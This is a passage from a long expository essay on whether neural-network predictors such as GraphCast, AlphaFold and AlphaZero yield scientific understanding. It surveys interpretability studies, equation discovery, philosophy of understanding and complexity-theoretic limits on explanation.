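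An autoencoder can find patterns that come from the weather data rather than from anything the network learned. The researchers therefore trained another autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random parameters. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, so these cycles are not evidence of learning. But most of its strongest features marked fixed regions of the globe, while many of the trained network's features followed weather systems. The researchers judged this difference by eye, from the 20 most active features of each.

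They also tested whether the cyclone feature affects the forecast. At every step of a ten-day forecast of Ida, they multiplied the feature's score by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 and let GraphCast continue. Higher multipliers strengthened the storm and lower ones weakened it, while its track stayed much the same. In a real cyclone, the pull towards the low pressure at the centre roughly balances the forces that push the rotating air outward, so the pressure pattern determines the wind. The altered storms mostly kept this balance, but the largest increase produced a runaway storm that could not exist.

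This is good evidence that GraphCast uses something like the concept of a cyclone. But which features an autoencoder finds depends partly on chance. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer with different random starting values and got five different sets of features. The best cyclone feature in each set had a typical F1 between 0.35 and 0.51. Information about a storm's position, strength and pressure pattern was always spread over several features, but not the same ones each time. Earlier autoencoder studies of GraphCast used only one autoencoder per layer, so the numbered features they report may reflect just one of several possible ways to divide up the same activity.

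The same researchers found a more stable pattern across layers. They compared the best cyclone feature in each of the 16 layers with the storm's present position and its position six hours later. The feature matched the present position better in the first seven layers and the later position better from the eighth layer on. GraphCast apparently moves the storm forward gradually from layer to layer.

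A simpler method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, used probes on Aurora, a weather network from Microsoft. One probe separated land from sea almost perfectly, as expected, because Aurora's input includes a land-sea map. A probe for hot weather found 95% of the cases in the warmest quarter but only 80% of those in the warmest hundredth. The data covered less than three days in July 2024, too short a period to show whether Aurora represents extreme heat poorly in general.

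None of this is yet a theory of the weather, because a theory would also have to state how the features in one layer produce those in the next. MacMillan and Ouellette leave that to future work. The description of the features is also long. The two tables of an autoencoder with 4,096 features contain about 4.2 million numbers, so one autoencoder for each of GraphCast's 16 layers would take about 67 million, nearly twice as many as GraphCast itself has.

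### Removing and boosting features

MacMillan and Ouellette had also noticed features that follow GraphCast's mesh rather than the weather. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, tested whether these features affect the forecast. They rotated the weather around the globe by angles between 45° and 270° and found six features that stayed at the same mesh points. Removing one of them raised the error in a 48-hour forecast of the height of the 500 hPa pressure level by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature of similar extent that always covered land made almost no difference.

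Most of the other mesh features had smaller effects, and the test used only six starting dates. Still, a meteorologist who examined only the features with a recognisable meaning would have missed one that the forecast depends on heavily. An explanation of how GraphCast makes its forecasts would have to include that feature, though a theory of the atmosphere would not, because the feature exists only in this network.

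Gu and Last then tried to use features to correct a known fault. GraphCast predicts too little deepening, or fall in central pressure, when a cyclone strengthens quickly. The researchers chose one feature associated with convection and one associated with rotating air near the ground, and studied seven such storms. They changed a feature's score f to

f′ = f + (s − 1) × max(f − f₀, 0)

where f₀ is its usual value at that place and season without a storm, and s is a scaling factor. With s = 0 the feature returns to its storm-free level, and with s above 1 its response to the storm grows.

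Returning the convection feature to its storm-free level removed a median of 2.5 hPa of the predicted deepening, and doing the same to the rotation feature removed 3.0 hPa. Resetting three unrelated features removed less than 0.1 hPa. But inside the storms the unrelated features were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so there was little to remove, which weakens the comparison.

Boosting the convection feature cut the error in central pressure by a median of 51%, when the researchers picked the best scaling factor for each storm afterwards. The best factor varied greatly. At s = 3 the error for Hurricane Michael fell by three-quarters, but the error for Typhoon Haishen more than tripled. A forecaster has to choose the factor before the storm develops, so Gu and Last also used, for each storm, the factor that had worked best on the other six. They compared the results with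 bias correction, which simply adds the average error on the other six storms to the forecast pressure:

| Method | Median error in central pressure |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | 6.4 hPa |
| Boosted convection feature | 7.4 hPa |
| Boosted rotation feature | 2.5 hPa |
| Bias correction | 2.3 hPa |

Boosting the convection feature made the forecasts worse. Boosting the rotation feature did nearly as well as bias correction overall, and better for three of the seven storms. It also changes the whole predicted storm consistently, while bias correction alters a single number. But the researchers measured all errors against the reanalysis, whose central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa too high, so even a forecast that matched it perfectly would have greatly understated the storms' strength.

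The features affect the forecast in the direction their names suggest. But Gu and Last could find the size of the effect only by running the network, whereas a modeller who changes a term in a physical equation can calculate it in advance.

### An energy function in AlphaFold

Biologists knew that a protein chain settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, but they had no formula that computed that energy both accurately and quickly. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued that AlphaFold 2 had learned one.

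Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold 2 candidate shapes for a protein, some nearly right and some badly wrong, through the input meant for the known structures of related proteins. They left out the related sequences, so the network could not use evolutionary signals. They scored each candidate by AlphaFold's confidence in its prediction and by how closely the prediction matched the candidate. These scores ranked the candidates by quality better than the best existing methods did, even though AlphaFold usually cannot find the right shape without related sequences. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that AlphaFold uses the related sequences to find the right region among the enormous number of possible shapes, and a learned approximation of the energy to refine the details. This would also explain why AlphaFold needs about 30 related sequences but gains little from more than 100.

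A real energy function should assign a higher energy to a protein's folded shape when a mutation makes the protein less stable. When Marina Pak and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2's confidence before and after single mutations in 2023, they found at most a weak relation to the measured change in stability. AlphaFold 3 also left drugs and ATP in binding sites that Masters and colleagues had destroyed. AlphaFold can tell good shapes from bad ones for natural sequences, as an energy function would, but it fails on altered proteins, where an energy function would be most useful to a chemist.

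Even if Roney and Ovchinnikov are right, the function is spread over 93 million parameters, and nobody has written it as a sum of terms for charge, shape and contact with water that a biologist could inspect. They may have found Anfinsen's old principle in the network, together with a numerical approximation that only the network can evaluate.

### Protein and DNA language models

Protein language models learn to fill in hidden amino acids in millions of natural sequences. One of them, Meta's ESM-2, can predict which parts of a protein chain touch each other without being given any related sequences. It might have learned some of the physics of folding or memorised what related sequences usually look like.

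In 2024 Zhidian Zhang, Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues found evidence that ESM-2 relies on memory. They replaced each amino acid in a protein with each of the 20 kinds and recorded how ESM-2's predictions changed at every other position. For a chain of 100 amino acids, this gives a 2,000 by 2,000 table. The pairs of positions that most influenced each other were mostly in contact in the folded protein. The table closely resembles the J terms that biologists had fitted to families of related sequences since around 2010, so ESM-2 had stored much the same statistics for a very large number of families.

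The researchers then hid most of a sequence. ESM-2 could often still predict a contact if it was given only the short stretches around the two positions. Such fragments are not enough to work out the contact from physics, because whether two parts touch depends on how the whole chain folds. ESM-2 seems instead to have stored a huge number of pairs of fragments that tend to occur together. This fits the failure that the study began with. When a cell makes a shortened version of a protein, with a piece missing from the middle, structure predictors built on language models often returned the original fold with a hole in it, which would not be stable.

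Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find many recognisable features in these models. In 2025 Elana Simon and James Zou reported that up to 2,548 features per layer of ESM-2 matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, compared with at most 46 neurons per layer.

The Arc Institute and the interpretability company Goodfire trained an autoencoder with about 33,000 features on the smaller version of Evo 2, the institute's DNA model. Some features marked the boundaries between the parts of a gene that encode protein and the parts that the cell cuts out. Others marked stretches of DNA that encode helices or strands in the finished protein, although Evo 2's training data contained no protein structures. One feature marked both the DNA of viruses that had inserted themselves into bacterial genomes and the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as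 a record of past infections. Goodfire later found that the distances between species in Evo 2's internal activity roughly match their distances on the tree of life.

These results show that a model can arrive at biologists' concepts from raw sequence. But they contain little new biology, partly because researchers label features by comparing them with databases of known genes, motifs and structures. This method can't distinguish a feature that represents something unknown from one that represents nothing. Simon and Zou did use a feature to find a motif that a database had failed to list for one protein, but the motif itself was already known.

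### What the orbit network had learned

In planetary motion the right theory is known, so researchers can check whether a network has found it. Vafa and colleagues showed that a transformer could predict orbits almost perfectly and still give a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. They got these laws by symbolic regression. A program starts with random formulas made from a list of operations, keeps those that fit the data best for their length, and alters and combines them over many rounds. In one sample, the formula that best matched the network's force predictions was

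F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

where m₁ is the mass of the planet. By this law, neither the mass of the star nor its distance matters.

A search for formulas can go wrong because of the search method itself, so the researchers also ran a test that didn't involve finding formulas. They made 100 small sets of examples in which the right answer was a simple function of the true masses, positions and velocities, and trained a copy of the network on each. If the network represented a solar system by those quantities, the copies should have given similar answers for systems in nearly the same state. They often did not, and they also gave similar answers for systems in very different states.

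Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. They trained networks on lists of moves to predict the next move, and the moves these networks ranked highest were legal more than 99% of the time. They then trained one network further to draw the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the board it drew frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept as much of the board as it needed to list the legal moves. The orbit network may similarly have kept only what it needed to predict the next position, and that prediction does not require knowing the force.

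One objection to the orbit result, made in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), is that training a network further on forces can overwrite what it had learned, and so destroy what the test is meant to measure. This is a reasonable worry about the method, but the paper does not show that the network had found Newton's law. The simplest formula it recovers by reading the network without changing it is F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16), in which the force grows with distance.

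Liu and colleagues, who found the force inside a network that saw only the last two positions, traced part of the failure to how the data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated random code at the start of training. The network had to learn from examples that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have found a law that depends on distance. The negative result therefore applies to one design, but it also shows that accurate predictions would not have revealed the fault.

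### Where equation discovery has worked

Three years before the orbit experiment, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the real solar system (*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, 2022). They used 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The network calculated a force between each pair of bodies and applied it to the two in opposite directions with equal strength. It then added up the forces on each body and divided the total by an adjustable number, which served as the body's mass, to get its acceleration. Symbolic regression on the learned force, with more than 100 million candidate formulas, gave Newton's law with nearly the right value of the constant G.

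The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose simulated planets drifted off course within months. When the researchers replaced the network's force with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The shorter description was more accurate here because the network's extra freedom had only let it fit noise and small errors.

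However, the researchers had built Newton's second and third laws into the network and chosen inputs that made the force law the same in every place and direction. That left only the dependence of the force on mass and distance to find. Lemos and colleagues state that the method would not have worked without these assumptions. Vafa and colleagues gave their transformer none of these assumptions. Together, the two results suggest that a search can complete a theory whose form people already know, but offer much less hope that researchers can use a general-purpose predictor to find a theory whose form nobody has thought of.

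Completing a partly known theory is still useful, and weather and climate models offer many chances to do it. Sundqvist's formula for cloud cover, for example, depends almost entirely on humidity. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues searched for a better one (*Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, 2023), using simulations with a 2.5 km grid, fine enough to show large storm clouds directly. They gave the search 24 quantities to choose from and required the formula to obey basic physical conditions. The best formula has 11 fitted numbers and accounts for 94% of the variation in cloud cover, about as much as neural networks do. It also adapted better than the other schemes to a different dataset, the ERA5 reanalysis.

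Two years later they put the formula into a full climate model (Grundner, Beucler and colleagues, 2025, *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*). They automatically retuned the model for each formula before comparing the new one with the old. The new formula reduced the error in cloud cover by 15% worldwide and by 76% over the Southern Ocean, where climate models have long had trouble, but it made the clouds over Canada and Greenland less accurate. When they warmed the sea surface by 4 °C in a 20-year simulation, the clouds changed in the directions expected from physics and other models. A modeller can read this formula and see how it will behave in air warmer than any in the data, which nobody can do with a neural network.

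Searching for a formula quickly becomes harder as the formulas get longer. With ten symbols to choose from, there are ten billion strings of ten symbols and 10²⁰ strings of twenty. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, note that a search for the whole law at once often returns a long formula without physical meaning. Their program works in stages. It went from Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, to the law of gravitation. They also used it to improve formulas for turbulent convection. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of Interpretable Physical Laws in Materials via Language-Model-Guided Symbolic Regression*, had a language model suggest which combinations of quantities make sense, which reduced the number of possibilities by a factor of about 100,000. Their new formulas for the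 stiffness of materials and two other properties are simpler and more accurate than earlier ones.

All of these formulas relate a few quantities, and the searches succeeded where a short relation already seemed likely to exist. No one has found a short formula that replaces GraphCast or AlphaFold as a whole. If the 12,111 weights in the polygenic score for height are separate accidents of biology, no search would find a short formula for height either.

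### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

A person might learn from a network without anyone writing down a theory. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any human by playing only against itself. In 2021 Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to read many familiar chess concepts, such as king safety, from AlphaZero's internal activity. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues then looked for concepts that human players did not have, and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

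They started from positions in which AlphaZero had considered two lines of play and preferred one. Write z⁺ for the network's internal activity along the preferred line and z⁻ for its activity along the rejected one. A concept is a list of weights v, most of them zero, for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

holds across many positions. The researchers kept a concept only if it passed two tests. First, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero had to play better in new positions after training on examples of the concept. Second, the concept had to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in games between strong human players.

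Each grandmaster first tried puzzles that illustrated a few of these concepts. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally, the grandmasters tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher than they had on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each set had only about a dozen puzzles, so the smallest of these gains may amount to a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to puzzles with surprising answers. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind the moves, but Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) notes, in its summary of a book excerpt by the journalist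 Grace Huckins, that it is hard to tell how completely. Nobody could check what they had learned against a statement of the concept, because the only exact statement is the list of weights.

Chess also suits this kind of teaching unusually well. A puzzle takes minutes, AlphaZero can supply as many as the teacher wants, and its answers are nearly always better than a human's. Newsroom America reports that science has no obvious equivalent, and that scientists would probably not accept a method they could use but not fully explain to their colleagues. Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, expects computers will soon produce physics solutions that physicists cannot understand. He hopes other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, can break such solutions into pieces small enough to follow.

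## The debate over whether prediction without theory is understanding

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves got better at its puzzles, although nobody put the ideas behind the moves into words. Philosophers disagree about whether people who learn this way understand anything new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that knowledge can come easily. Anyone can know that it is raining by looking outside, without knowing why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding usually takes more work, and it concerns the connections among many facts. Statisticians have argued about a practical version of this question since 2001.

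### Two cultures in statistics

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume a formula for how nature turns inputs into outcomes, fit it to data, and draw conclusions from the result. Algorithmic modellers treat that process as unknown and accept any procedure that predicts new cases well. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians were data modellers, and he thought they were wrong. He had spent thirteen years as a consultant to clients who paid for answers that worked.

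One of Breiman's examples uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard formula that doctors can read, had an error of 17.4%, and its weights suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most. A regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives. Breiman then used a random forest, in which many decision trees (branching series of yes-or-no questions) vote on the answer. Its error was 12.3%. Nobody can read a forest, so he shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and measured how much the error rose. He found that the regression had pointed to the wrong variables. Shuffling variables 12 and 17 raised the error most, and a forest with either one alone had an error of 14.3%.

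Breiman concluded that statisticians should want accurate information about nature, and that a model need not be simple to provide it. But he also found that equally accurate models can give different accounts of the same data. He trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting values and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. Similarly, five training runs of the autoencoders on GraphCast gave five different sets of features.

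David Cox, a statistician at Oxford, replied in the same journal issue. He accepted black boxes for short-term forecasts of floods or the economy, where conditions stay close to those in the data. But people often want predictions for different conditions, such as how many fewer Americans would get cancer if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. The later record mostly fits his distinction. Neural networks took over much of everyday weather forecasting. But deep-learning models did no better than deliberately simple methods at predicting what happens when researchers alter a gene. The distinction is not sharp, though, because the newer weather networks also predict record heat well.

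A readable formula does not necessarily answer Cox's kind of question either, because a regression can be readable and still only describe the data. Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections*, recalls that he first took Breiman to be separating models that describe data from causal models of the process that generates them.

### "Correlation is enough"

In *The End of Theory* (2008), Anderson, then the editor of Wired magazine, went much further than Breiman. He argued that with enough data, scientists could stop looking for models, because "Correlation is enough." He cited Google, which ranked web pages by their links without knowing why one page was better than another, and the geneticist Craig Venter, who had discovered thousands of species by sequencing DNA from seawater without knowing what any of them looked like. Three days later, *The End of Theory?* (2008), a reply from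 Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, called the essay a new low point for the magazine.

Anderson expected biology to replace theory with correlation, and genetics partly did when geneticists gave up candidate genes and searched the whole genome. But they could not tell from correlations alone how much of their score's ability to predict schooling came from the effects of a person's own DNA, or that their score for height would work badly in other populations. More data of the same kind would not have revealed either problem. They exposed the first with studies within families, which they knew would be informative because they had a theory of how children inherit genes.

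Scientists have nevertheless moved towards prediction. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched scientific publications for the names of 255 techniques and found at least one in 4.9 million papers. In health and social science, predictive methods are displacing interpretable ones. Deep learning drove the change from 2015 to 2021, and since 2022 researchers have also relied on commercial models whose training data they cannot inspect. The count probably misses many routine regressions because it covers only techniques named in a title or abstract.

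### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, describes a student who memorised an entire logical proof for an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. A trained logician remembers a few rules and the general plan, and can rebuild the rest. From such cases Wilkenfeld draws a definition: one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more information about it, of the kind that is useful in the situation, from an accurate and shorter description. He measures length by

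L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of the data's description given that hypothesis. Suppose 1,000 digits alternate between 0 and 1 except for five errors. Listing every digit takes 1,000 bits. If the rule takes 20 bits and the position of each error takes about 10, the whole description takes about 70.

Galton's method of averaging the parents' heights explains about 44% of the variation in height, and the score with 12,111 variants explains 40%. So on Wilkenfeld's account, oddly, someone who knows Galton's rule understands height at least as well as someone with the list of variants, if the purpose is to predict how tall people will be. The rule is useless for saying which stretches of DNA matter. Wilkenfeld can accept that the answer changes with the purpose, because his definition of understanding depends on what information is useful in the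 situation.

GraphCast shows why a short description is not enough for understanding. Its 36.7 million parameters summarise a training record of about 13 trillion numbers, although recovering the record exactly would also require storing the forecast errors. No one can hold that many parameters in mind. Wilkenfeld requires compression that a person can use, so by that standard having a copy of GraphCast does not give someone an understanding of the weather.

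Compression also seems to matter inside networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. Its internal complexity typically falls when this happens, apparently because a more general method replaces the memorised cases. The new method is shorter, but a person may still be unable to follow it.

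### Seeing consequences and knowing explanations

In 2005 Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, and Dennis Dieks connected understanding with the skill of recognising a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. They proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists who can do this. On their account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an intelligible theory of it that also passes the usual empirical tests. For example, anyone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, since faster molecules hit the walls harder.

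Meteorologists can see how some kinds of weather will behave without calculating it. Charney's single equation is enough for them to see that air moving north must curve back south, but they have to calculate whether it will rain in Paris next Thursday. Interpretability researchers can do a little of this kind of reasoning with GraphCast. Suppressing a convection feature weakened the predicted storms, as expected from its name, but boosting it to correct the forecasts made them worse.

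The skill can also mislead people. Psychiatrists thought they could see how the serotonin transporter gene would affect someone under stress. De Regt's definition excludes this case because the theory failed its tests. But because the reasoning was easy, psychiatrists were more likely to overlook the lack of evidence.

In *EMU Defended*, Khalifa challenges philosophers to show that such theories of understanding add anything new. He argues for an "explanatory model of understanding" (EMU), which describes everything important about scientific understanding in terms of how people know explanations. In a 2017 book, he added that understanding comes in degrees. One person has a better understanding of why something happens than another if she grasps more of the correct explanations and how they fit together, or if her grasp is closer to the knowledge that scientists get by comparing rival explanations.

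On this account, AlphaFold has added a lot to the understanding of what proteins do, but much less to the understanding of how they fold. Biologists can use the shapes it predicts to explain other things, such as why a drug fits its target. But AlphaFold doesn't explain why a particular protein has its particular shape. Neither does the energy funnel, which explains only why a chain can fold at all.

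### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model's opacity matters less than people think. She starts with a model anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin whose neighbours were less than 30% its own kind to the nearest empty square. He repeated this until no coin moved, and the board ended up segregated. This showed that mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they had done so anywhere. Many years passed before researchers found limited evidence that such preferences had segregated real cities.

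Schelling lacked evidence that the causes in his model operate in real cities, and knowing more about the order in which the coins moved would not have provided it. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty", and thinks it is also the main limit on what neural networks can help us understand.

Genetics supports her view. The polygenic score for schooling is a long sum that a person could check by hand, but geneticists still lacked evidence about causes. The studies within families supplied some of that evidence without making the score more transparent. Hakim and Masanam's tests of Pangu-Weather supplied similar evidence for an opaque model.

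Critics accept Sullivan's argument only for a weak kind of understanding. They reply that to explain why a storm grew, a meteorologist has to know what the model responded to, and therefore something about how it works. In later work, Sullivan agrees that the high-level features a model relies on matter, but writes that its inner details do not. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she adds that people need more outside evidence and more transparency when errors would do more harm.

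Link uncertainty also varies with the question. Biologists have excellent evidence that AlphaFold 3 can predict how other molecules bind to many natural proteins, but this evidence did not extend to the altered binding sites that Masters and colleagues tested.

Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares neural networks to toy models like Schelling's, which can be useful even though they don't resemble what they model. Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) treats neural networks as phenomenological models, which fit observations without describing what produces them. Moody's chart of friction in pipes is one such model, since it contains nothing about eddies. If neural networks are like the chart, more evidence makes them more trustworthy but doesn't make them explanations.

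### Computations that nobody can follow

Scientific models were opaque before neural networks. In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant steps, and essentially opaque if that person could never know them. A conventional ten-day weather forecast is opaque in this sense, although people wrote every equation in it. Checking its 1.7 trillion grid-point updates at one per second would take about 54,000 years. GraphCast adds a further difficulty because most of its numbers have no known meaning, whereas each update in a physical model represents something a meteorologist can name, such as heat moving from one grid box to the next.

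Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that the harm done by opacity depends on how scientists use a model. If a network only suggests an idea, and scientists then test it by other means, the network's opacity does not weaken their conclusion. For example, a computer search produced the formula for cloud cover, and climate modellers could read it and test it in a full model. Opacity matters when the network's output is itself the reason to believe something. A city that evacuates because of a hurricane forecast cannot test the forecast first, so it has to rely on the model's past accuracy, as people have always done with forecasts they could not follow.

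AlphaFold's predictions often fall somewhere in between. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, notes that drug developers take a structure from its database, design molecules around it, and go to the laboratory only much later, when they test some of the molecules. She sets out three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are scientific knowledge too.
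- Scientific knowledge cannot be "strongly opaque", meaning that no human knows it or has any way to reach it.

They conflict because nobody knows the principle by which AlphaFold gets its answers. Zakharova gives up the ban on strong opacity. She follows the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that science as a whole can know things that no individual scientist knows. She still insists that predictions need a known basis. Her example is a guru who has a good record of predicting which future discoveries will deserve a Nobel Prize, but whom nobody would credit with having already made them.

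Her solution works only if AlphaFold contains a general principle of folding, and she assumes for the sake of argument that it does. The evidence is mixed, since AlphaFold seems to have something like an energy function for natural proteins but fails on altered ones. If it doesn't contain a general principle, she has to give up one of the claims she wanted to keep.

Weather forecasters trust GraphCast because of its record, without the known basis that Zakharova demands. She would answer that a record gives only odds, and that knowing the odds of a lottery is not the same as knowing that one's ticket will lose. But a relief agency that acts on flood forecasts needs only the odds, as long as they are calibrated.

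### Should science insist on theories people can follow?

Winsberg argues in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor* that simple theories may work in some parts of nature, but scientists have no reason to expect them everywhere and need not insist on them in the rest. Newton could ignore the atoms in a planet because their details do not affect its orbit. In a protein, many forces act at about the same scale and none can be ignored, so scientists cannot derive its shape from its sequence using a small set of laws.

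Turbulence partly supports him. Eddies in a pipe come in every size from the pipe's width down, with no gap that would let engineers ignore the small ones, and every practical closure contains fitted numbers. But Kolmogorov found a short law for the statistics of small eddies, and a computer search produced a short formula for cloud cover. Scientists who stopped looking for simple theories would miss such results.

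The physicist Mario Krenn says it is unacceptable for physics to have results that no physicist understands. *AI's black box problem* (Malone, 2026) raises the prospect of such results for physicists in general. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues turned de Regt's criterion into a test. An AI system explains a theory to a human student, and a referee questions both of them about new situations. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the system has understood the theory and passed it on. AlphaZero's lessons came close to meeting half of this test, because the grandmasters improved on new puzzles but nobody gave or received an explanation.

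Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, also consider understanding the main goal of science. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, gives practical reasons to want it, which apply even to someone who cares only about results. People who can follow a theory can find errors in it, apply it elsewhere by analogy and recognise when it will fail. If scientists cannot follow their theories, he warns, they might need AI to explain them as well as to produce them.

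Weather forecasting is good evidence for his practical argument. Accuracy scores did not show that tiny errors grew too slowly in Pangu-Weather or that ECMWF's network produced a faulty tropical circulation. Researchers found both faults because they already knew how the atmosphere should behave. So even if Winsberg is right that scientists can predict without a simple theory, they may still need one to check the predictor.

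### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording proposed that people already have a compact theory of trained networks, one that describes how engineers make them. It consists of the architecture (how the parts connect), the objective (what training rewards) and the learning rule (how training changes the weights). These fit into a few pages, and an engineer who knows them can build variants for new problems. Someone with only the finished weights could do little with them beyond the original task. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advised neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

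Gao and Ganguli (2015) had already raised this question about artificial networks in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*. They noted that researchers know every connection of such a network, its learning rule and all its training data, but still have to ask what it would mean to understand how it computes.

Knowing how a model was built and trained lets people predict qualitative consequences of the kind de Regt has in mind. GraphCast's training rewards forecasting the average of possible outcomes, so people can tell without running it that its long-range forecasts will be blurred. They can also expect AlphaFold to be less accurate on antibodies, because it relies on mutations that occur in pairs.

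The main objection is that the recipe does not determine what a given network will do. Breiman's 100 training runs used the same recipe and ended in 32 different solutions. No one deduced from GraphCast's recipe that one of the features most important to its forecasts would follow the mesh instead of the weather. The breeder's equation has the same limit, since it predicts the average fleece of a flock but cannot predict the fleece of a particular lamb.

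Lillicrap and Kording accept that their proposal leaves this gap, which they attribute mainly to the training data. They still think someone might one day find a way to describe trained networks compactly. If that is impossible, they suggest that researchers look for a way to prove it.

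## Can a faithful explanation be much smaller than what it explains?

Several recent papers attempt the kind of proof that Lillicrap and Kording asked for, using Kolmogorov complexity as a mathematical measure of explanation size. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string of bits is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a very low K, because a one-line program can print it. K depends on the programming language, but changing the language adds at most the length of a translator program, which is the same for every string.

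### Why most rules have no short description

There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits, but far fewer short programs. The number of programs more than c bits shorter than n is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1

Fewer than 2^(n−c) binary programs are more than c bits shorter than an n-bit string. Each program prints at most one string, so these programs can print fewer than one in 2^c of the 2ⁿ strings of that length. For example, fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

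The same counting argument applies to rules. Suppose a bank decides whether to grant a loan based on the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so a table with one bit per combination describes the bank's rule completely. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such tables, and fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the table, so a typical rule needs essentially its full table. Parity is a rare exception. The rule "grant the loan if the number of yeses is odd" replaces all 1,024 entries, even though changing any single answer changes the decision.

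Descriptions can be shorter if they may contain errors. For any rule, one can list 600 of the decisions exactly and give the other 424 cases whichever decision is more common among them. This is wrong in at most 212 cases, or 21%, and takes about 600 bits plus a fixed instruction for using the list. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, calculates that a given description has a chance below e^(−128) of matching a random ten-input rule in more than three-quarters of cases. There are too few descriptions of up to about 170 bits for any of them to be likely to match that well. Rao states the result for descriptions almost as long as the table, but the 600-bit list is a counterexample. His calculation supports the result only up to about 18% of the table's length.

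The counting argument shows that almost all long strings have no short description, but nobody can prove this about a particular long string. Suppose someone could prove that a certain string needs a program of more than a million bits. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves this about some string, and print that string. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the proof. So if "short" means only program length, the proof that Lillicrap and Kording hoped for cannot exist for any particular large network.

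### Three theorems about explaining AI systems

Rao's complexity gap theorem treats an AI system f and its explanation g as functions from inputs to outputs, and K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. If their outputs always matched, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f would have a program shorter than its shortest one, which is impossible.

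The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of K, and it doesn't show where or how often the explanation is wrong. One wrong output in 10²⁰ would satisfy it. Rao also argues that explanations grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for systems whose outputs change smoothly. A table that divides each input into ten steps needs 100 entries for two inputs and 10²⁰ for twenty. But an explanation shorter than the table may exist. For example, the average of twenty inputs also changes smoothly and can be described in one line.

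*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a 2026 conference paper, considers explanations that people can use and check without the original model. Such an explanation has to produce outputs by itself, so its length includes every table, correction and certificate that a user needs. The paper proves that anyone could turn an exact explanation of this kind into a program that reproduces the recorded behaviour, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.

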